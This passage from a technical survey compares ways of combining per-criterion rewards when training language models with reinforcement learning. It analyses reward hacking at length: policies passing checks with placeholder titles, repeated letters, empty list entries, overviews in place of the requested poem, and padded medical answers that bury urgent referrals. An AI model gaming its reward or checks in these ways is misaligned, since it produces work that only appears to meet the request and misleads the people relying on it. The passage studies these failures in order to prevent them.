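The saving in computation is more convincing. The model can predict which criteria will be most informative about the current drafts, so the judge can skip the others. Checking half the criteria shortened training steps by 24% to 29% on medical and science questions. Average scores across all four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of those from ordinary GRPO with every criterion checked. Much of the judging was evidently redundant, because between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every draft in a group and so added nothing to the differences between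 drafts in an ordinary average.

The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. This is plausible for a medical rubric, where a well-informed answer tends to satisfy many criteria. In the reported data, the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The assumption is less plausible for a user's constraints. Whether a poem has commas is weak evidence of whether it suits a six-year-old, so one should not be inferred from the other when computing the reward.

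### Rescaling before the sum

Scores for a criterion can also bunch together. If a criterion measures how closely a response matches a reference text, responses with one mistake and with ten may both score above 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stretches the scores on each criterion within a group of responses before summing them. If some responses score below a threshold and others above it, the scores are spread from 0 to 1. If all are above it, they are spread from 0.5 to 1. If all are below it, they are spread only from 0 to 0.5, so that stretching doesn't turn a failing response into a success.

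With a threshold of 0.5, tone scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.98 would become 0.50, 0.63, 0.75 and 1. Widening the gaps is useful if the differences are real. But a gap of 0.02 between a classifier's probabilities may well be noise, and the rule would make it about six times as large.

Yu and colleagues then apply a gate that sets the whole reward to 0 if the response fails an essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. This works with their judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. It would work poorly with a classifier, because after stretching only the top draft in a group gets a full 1. A good poem that came second on both tone and audience would count as partly satisfying both and get a reward of 0.

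A vision-language model trained with the new method had a higher average over 15 benchmarks than one trained on verifiable final answers. The average rose from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first training dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second, and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. The new method also added rubrics and a trained judge, so the gains don't show that the stretching or the gate helped.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA go further and normalize each reward separately. Their method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), computes for each reward k

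A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k in the group) / (standard deviation of r_k in the group)

It adds these up for each response, then normalizes the sums over the whole training batch. Suppose the constraints on the four drafts from the beginning of this section were a sentence limit, a title, a ban on commas and a playful tone.

| Constraints met | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence limit | −1.41 | −2.15 |
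| Sentence limit, title | 0 | −0.15 |
| Sentence limit, tone | 0 | +0.15 |
| Sentence limit, title, no commas | +1.41 | +2.15 |

The two middle drafts tie under GRPO. GDPO ranks the playful one slightly higher, because two drafts have a title and only one is playful. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to constraints that few drafts meet or that few miss. GDPO's advantages also reflect how many constraints a draft wins by. In a group of two, a draft that wins on two constraints gets twice the summed advantage of a draft that wins on one, while GRPO gives both the same advantage.

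One of Liu and colleagues' examples is wrong. In it, two of three responses meet only the first requirement and the third meets only the second, so each response totals 1. They claim that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and, with equal weights, sum to zero. GDPO can break ties like this only when there are more than two rewards.

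In five runs on a tool-use task, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness, which ranged from −3 to 3, and format, which ranged from 0 to 1. This difference in range matters because a reward with high variance can dominate the sum, as *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, explains. On AIME mathematics problems, GDPO gave up to 6.3% higher accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while keeping more responses short. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO for image generation when a judge scores several test points per output.

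Constraint verdicts share a scale from 0 to 1, so this correction matters less for them. Liu and colleagues also tested only two or three rewards at a time. With a classifier's probabilities, GDPO would stretch tone scores between 0.70 and 0.72 until they were as spread out as scores between 0.05 and 0.95. Similar rescaling made rankings worse on PointRubric. GDPO therefore looks safer with yes-or-no verdicts, although a single wrong "yes" in a large group would still get extra weight.

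### Testing the rules on the same verdicts

All of these rules still produce one number per response, which both GRPO and GDPO apply to every token. A better rule can rank whole drafts more accurately, but it cannot penalize the word "perspicacious" specifically.

Comparing the rules takes less work than comparing scorers, because the same verdicts can be reused for every rule. Researchers could collect several drafts for each of a few hundred instructions, have people label whether each draft meets each constraint, and run the classifier once. They could then calculate each rule's rewards and measure how often the rule prefers the draft that meets more constraints. They could also measure how often it picks out the drafts that meet every constraint, since a rule may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

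The best few rules would then need full training runs, repeated with different random seeds, using the same policy, classifier and instructions for every rule. The most useful candidates are the average of probabilities, the average of yes-or-no verdicts, the all-or-nothing reward, clipped scores and GDPO. The comparison should cover a weak and a strong starting policy and instructions with two, five and ten constraints, since all-or-nothing rewards should do worst with a weak policy and many constraints. If a strong policy trained with averaging still satisfied every constraint on more prompts than one trained with the all-or-nothing reward, there would be little reason to use the all-or-nothing reward. If it did so on fewer prompts, the better rule would depend on how much a user values a response that is nearly right.

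## How the rewards hold up under optimization

A classifier that is accurate before training can still be a poor reward, because training changes the responses it scores. Suppose 1% of the policy's cat poems end every line with an exclamation mark, and the classifier scores all of them as playful, including the solemn ones. On a test set, this flaw lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. But under GRPO, these poems tend to score higher than the others in their groups, so the policy writes more of them and the flaw can come to affect most of its output. The reward then rises even though the poems are no more playful, which is reward hacking.

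A bad response can get a high reward for three reasons, and a more accurate checker would fix only the first. First, the checker may be wrong, for example if it passes a solemn poem as playful. Second, the list of constraints may omit a requirement, so that a playful poem about a dog meets every constraint because none of them requires a cat. Third, the aggregation may let easy criteria make up for failing an important one, so that a poem no six-year-old could understand still gets 0.8 for its title, length, punctuation and tone.

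### When the checker is wrong

In an August 2025 paper, Ren and colleagues removed the programs that check hard constraints and let the classifier score everything, using Distill-Qwen-7B as the policy.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Programs and classifier | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 49.1 | 46.7 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 | 59.0 |
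| Collie | 25.2 | 27.0 | 20.1 |

They conclude that the programs are necessary to prevent reward hacking. The table better supports the claim Ren and colleagues make in the later paper, which is only that programs check hard constraints reliably. Without the programs, the policy kept more than half of its improvement on four of the five benchmarks, and only on Collie was it worse after training than before. To demonstrate hacking, they would need to show that the classifier's scores for hard constraints rose while the programs' results on the same drafts did not improve. They could have run the programs without using them in the reward, but they report no such comparison.

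The classifier may also have had little training on hard constraints. Its 14,058 training examples make 7,029 pairs, fewer than the 8,101 soft constraints in the five-constraint instructions alone, and Ren and colleagues describe it as a model for soft constraints. If so, it would make many mistakes on hard constraints, whether or not the policy learned to exploit those mistakes. But random mistakes usually slow learning, and the five-point loss on Collie suggests that some of the mistakes pushed the policy in a consistent direction.

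Ren and colleagues report that in the normal training runs, with programs included, the reward rose from about 0.55 to 0.70 by step 200 for both Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then levelled off. The share of constraints met on the benchmarks, an independent but only roughly comparable measure, rose by less.

| Policy | Training reward | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
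| Distill-Qwen-7B | about +15 points | +9.7 | +5.7 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about +15 points | +4.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 |

Some of this gap is harmless, because a policy usually improves more on its training instructions than on new ones, and the reward curves may include the mathematics and science questions. But the classifier's probability that a poem is playful can also rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without the poem getting better. The two policies gained about the same amount of reward, yet one improved more than twice as much as the other on every benchmark, so the reward poorly predicts the size of the improvement.

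The classifier's positive examples always came from longer prompts than its negative ones, so it could have learned to favour long answers. On instruction-following tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses grew throughout training. Distill-Qwen-7B's grew briefly and then shrank, which would be surprising if the classifier mainly rewarded length. In the August runs, Ren and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the original model, but they stopped after 260 steps, and a longer run could have turned out differently.

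Peng and colleagues plotted the reward over the first 200 steps of VerIF training with different checkers. With code alone, the reward stayed low and grew little. With a language model alone, the reward was higher and grew much faster, but the resulting policy was slightly worse than with VerIF's combination of code and a language model. They suggest that a language model may be easier to "fit or hack" than code.

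The reward curves alone can't establish reward hacking, because the checkers apply different standards. A judge that miscounts words may pass drafts that code would fail, so its reward can be higher even if the policy does nothing to exploit it. The policy trained with QwQ-32B as its only checker also improved by 13 points on IFEval, so any hacking did limited damage. Slow reward growth is not a good sign either. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the judge of soft constraints, the reward started higher than with QwQ-32B and grew little, and the policy improved only about half as much on IFEval. That judge probably passed most drafts from the start, which gave the policy little to learn from.

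Generative judges have known weaknesses that a policy might exploit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that VerIF's judge may be biased and vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A judge reads the response as part of its own prompt, so wording in the response can influence the verdict without helping it meet the constraint. A judge that also learns during training can become more lenient. This happened when Dash and colleagues had a policy check its own work, and it came to approve almost everything.

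A classifier doesn't write a verdict that such wording could steer, but it is still a language model with a different output layer, and it could give high scores for superficial features. Its probabilities may make these features easier to find. If a policy adds an exclamation mark and the tone score rises from 0.55 to 0.60, its reward rises slightly, whereas the reward from a yes-or-no judge would stay the same until the verdict changed. Ren and colleagues tested the classifier's accuracy and its usefulness in training, but not whether it could be fooled. Peng and colleagues did not attack a constraint-wise classifier either, so neither group's results show how much optimization pressure one can withstand.

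### When the list leaves something out

The training examples printed by Ren and colleagues contain only a response and one constraint, so the classifier isn't given the original task. In the role-play example, it can detect whether the answer sets a time limit, but not whether anyone asked about the characters in the answer.

The rest of the reward does not make up for this, because the reward averages the scores for the added constraints and has no term for the seed instruction. The easiest instructions to exploit are the 1,228 whose only added constraint is a hard one, about 9% of the instruction-following data, because their reward depends only on a program's check. For example, one of the printed hard constraints requires the letter "i" to appear at least four times. If that were the only constraint, a response of "iiii" would earn the full reward, whatever the task.

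The policies show no sign of having gone this far. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and an instruction-tuned model asked for a poem will rarely write four letters. The trained policies also improved on several benchmarks where a model judges the content. But the reward does not encourage staying on task, so the policies depend on earlier training for that.

The classifier could not have learned to check whether a response does the task from Ren and colleagues' pseudo-labels, because every prompt in a series contains the same seed instruction. A simple extension would pair each response with the seed instruction from a different series and label the pair 0. A poem about a cat would then be a negative example for "write a poem about a dog" and a positive example for its own seed instruction. The method would still need no human labels, and would add only one more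 classifier check per response.

An omission caused trouble in the checklist method RLCF. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that early models trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the cat poem, a model might describe a playful poem in which a curious cat explores a garden. A judge could answer yes to "Is the cat curious?" and "Is the tone playful?" even though the model wrote no poem. This happened even though RLCF's judge scores responses only before training starts.

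Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum importance weight of 100. The response must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context. They do not report how common the overviews were or how many remained afterwards.

The universal requirement is still only one item in a weighted average. Suppose a checklist has five other items, also with weights of 100. An overview that scores 95 on those five and 20 on the universal requirement averages 82.5, which is higher than the average for a real poem that scores 80 on all six.

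Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, use a stricter remedy. Their example is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, the same format as in the cat poem. A model can pass the program's check by returning the word "title" in brackets, copied from the instruction. Their method therefore adds an IntentCheck, in which a language model works out what the user wants and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is

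reward = IntentCheck AND every program AND every model-judged criterion

and each part is either 0 or 1. A response that fails the IntentCheck earns nothing, however many constraints it meets.

To measure hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite four kinds of shortcut:

- copying a placeholder instead of replacing it
- filling a list with empty entries
- repeating a word or letter to reach a required count
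- copying section markers without writing the sections.

The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which a response matches at least one known shortcut. The reward does not include this measure, so training does not directly teach the policy to avoid detection.

In the reported experiments, IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. When only programs supplied the reward, the rate peaked at 65.7% during training. A penalty for drifting away from the original model did not solve the problem. An IntentCheck with 7 billion parameters reduced hacking almost as well as one with 32 billion, which suggests that recognizing an empty answer is easier than judging a subtle constraint.

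One version without the IntentCheck reached 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate. IFEval's programs would also accept the placeholder title, so the benchmark misses the same shortcut as the reward. IFEval is therefore weaker evidence for any method that trains with similar programs, including the classifier method and VerIF. The trap instructions are also limited because they detect only shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

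A classifier-based reward could include an intent check without becoming all-or-nothing. The average over constraints would be multiplied by the intent verdict, which is 0 or 1. If the prompt asked for a cat poem, a dog poem would then earn 0, while a cat poem that missed some constraints would keep its partial credit. This would take one short judge call per response. Wrongly failing a response would cancel its whole reward, so the check should fail only responses that clearly miss the task.

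### When easy criteria pay for an important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, examines how verdicts on individual criteria are combined into a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions with rubrics of about 20 to 30 criteria. A judge gave a verdict on each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of those verdicts. The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training optimizes. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practicing clinicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the clinicians' criteria out of training.

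Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the referral not be buried in text.

The researchers call the cause compensation. In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. If a correct decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, they add the same amount, though the reminder is much easier to produce. A policy can therefore miss the decision and make up the lost reward with advice nobody requested.

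They tested this incentive before any training by making one specific edit to each of the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | One score for the list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
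| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the reward eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowers it. A paraphrase changes the reward by about one point, so the drop from deleting the advice is barely distinguishable from noise. Grouping removes the reward for naming an item but hardly increases the penalty for deleting the advice.

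ProRubric, the proposed remedy, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. For group k,

s_k = product of q_i over the criteria in the group

w_k = sum of |w_i| over the same criteria

reward = (w_1 s_1 + … + w_K s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where q_i is 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes something to avoid, complying means avoiding it.

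The five constraints on the cat poem could form two groups, one for the title, sentence limit and commas, and one for tone and audience. If the constraints have equal weights, the groups add 0.6 and 0.4 to the reward, each only when all its constraints are met. Suppose the policy gets the tone right 90% of the time and the audience right 20% of the time, independently. Under a flat average, improving either one raises the expected reward at the same rate, 0.2. Under grouping, the rate is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for tone and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for audience, so the policy gains more from improving the constraint it usually misses. But the group rewards are still added together, so the policy could ignore both tone and audience and still get 0.6 from the first group.

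A language model writes the groups once before training. It rewrites each one as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

The table shows the effect of each reward on Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
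|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that the aggregation caused part of the loss. They support ProRubric less strongly, because it did no better in medicine than a single overall score. On science questions, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2. A version with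 partial credit for each group reached 36.3 in medicine, so the strict product doesn't seem to be essential.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness close to its original 54.1. In a repeat experiment with regular checkpoints, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. ProRubric slowed the decline, with appropriateness still at 50.3 at step 50 but down to 35.3 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses gave higher appropriateness than any of these rewards, 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered scores by 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond.

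Wrong verdicts by the training judge, a Doubao model, may also have contributed to the decline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which belongs to a different model family, scored both measures. Of the clinicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed, another Doubao model marked 27.5% as passed before the policy was trained and about 45% after it was trained with the weighted sum. The policy may have learned to write answers that Doubao models in particular tend to approve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also imperfect, although it agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a balanced F1 score).

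The researchers also tested adding one fixed criterion, similar to RLCF's universal requirement, that the response answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage did not fall. Adding this one criterion to a plain sum therefore helped about as much as grouping. However, the criterion mainly penalized length. Adding rubric terms to the untrained model's answers raised the share that failed it from 54% to 82%, while deleting the key sentence from the answers raised it only to 57%.

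### From medical rubrics to a user's constraints

A policy has fewer ways to make up for a missed criterion when it is graded on a user's constraints than when it is graded on a medical rubric. A model wrote the medical criteria, and many of them reward an answer for mentioning something the patient never asked about, so a policy can earn more by adding paragraphs. The cat poem has five constraints, all of which the user wants, and one of them limits its length, so adding a paragraph about the history of cats would earn nothing.

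The effect also varied by subject. The researchers compared four subjects on 200 prompts each, scoring responses on criteria such as whether they answer the main request first and avoid repetition. Training with the weighted sum lowered these scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Writing is the closest of the four to the cat poem, so this result is encouraging. It is not a direct test, because the writing rubrics had around 30 criteria and the researchers do not know why the scores improved.

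With five constraints, a policy that fails the audience constraint can still earn 0.8 by meeting the other four. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the trained policies met every constraint on more prompts than before training, so they did not simply concentrate on the easy constraints. But the main benchmarks, like the reward, mostly count the constraints a response meets, so their scores reflect coverage more than appropriateness. Most policies barely improved on WritingBench, which measures writing quality more broadly.

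VerIF provides better evidence, because Peng and colleagues also tested their policies on general requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model compares whole answers, TULU 3 SFT rose from 7.9 to 22.0 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 16.6 to 15.5. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, TULU 3 SFT rose from 6.3 to 7.0 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 5.7 to 5.9. Neither model collapsed as the one in medicine did. But VerIF gives one verdict on all the soft constraints together, so these results are little evidence of how a sum of separate verdicts would hold up.

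Grouping would also be harder to justify for a user's constraints. Medical criteria belong together because they describe stages of care, such as ruling out an emergency, whereas a ban on commas has no such connection to a playful tone. Putting all five constraints into one group also makes the reward all-or-nothing. In the medical experiments, treating the whole rubric as one group gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of the response groups. The task itself most needs protection from compensation by other items, but Ren and colleagues' reward omits it. An intent check that can cancel the reward is therefore a better way to apply the ProRubric result here than grouping commas with tone.

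### Measuring how long a reward lasts

To find out which reward holds up longest under optimization, researchers would have to train past the point where the reward levels off. They could train the same policy on the same instructions, using separate verdicts from either the classifier or QwQ-32B as the reward, each with and without an intent check. Programs would check the hard constraints in every run. The runs should last at least 1,000 steps, about four times as long as Ren and colleagues', and use several random seeds.

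Every 50 steps, people would label a sample of responses without knowing which reward produced them. They would judge whether each response meets each constraint and whether it does the task, then compare it with the untrained policy's response without seeing the list of constraints. Most importantly, the labels would show when human ratings start to fall while the reward keeps rising. They would also show why. If the checker passes constraints that people say the response missed, the checker is wrong. If its verdicts are right and the response meets every constraint but people still dislike it, the list is incomplete. If the response misses an important constraint and still earns a high reward, the problem is how the verdicts are aggregated.

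The comparison should use the distance between the trained and original policies as well as the number of training steps, because one reward may change the policy faster than another. It should also include the highest human rating each policy reaches before its ratings decline, because a classifier whose policy peaks at a lower rating would be a poor choice even if the decline came later.

Two cheaper tests could come first. One is to sample 1,000 responses to each of a few instructions, select the highest-scoring ones under each scorer, and have people rate them. If human ratings fall as the selection gets stricter, the scorer has flaws that a policy could learn to exploit.

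The other is to repeat the edit test on the classifier. Researchers could edit a few hundred poems by changing the cat to a dog, adding exclamation marks, inserting a line announcing that the poem is for young children, or replacing words like "perspicacious" with simpler ones. Only the simpler words should raise the audience score much. If the announcement raises it just as much, the policy can earn the same reward without making the poem easier to read.
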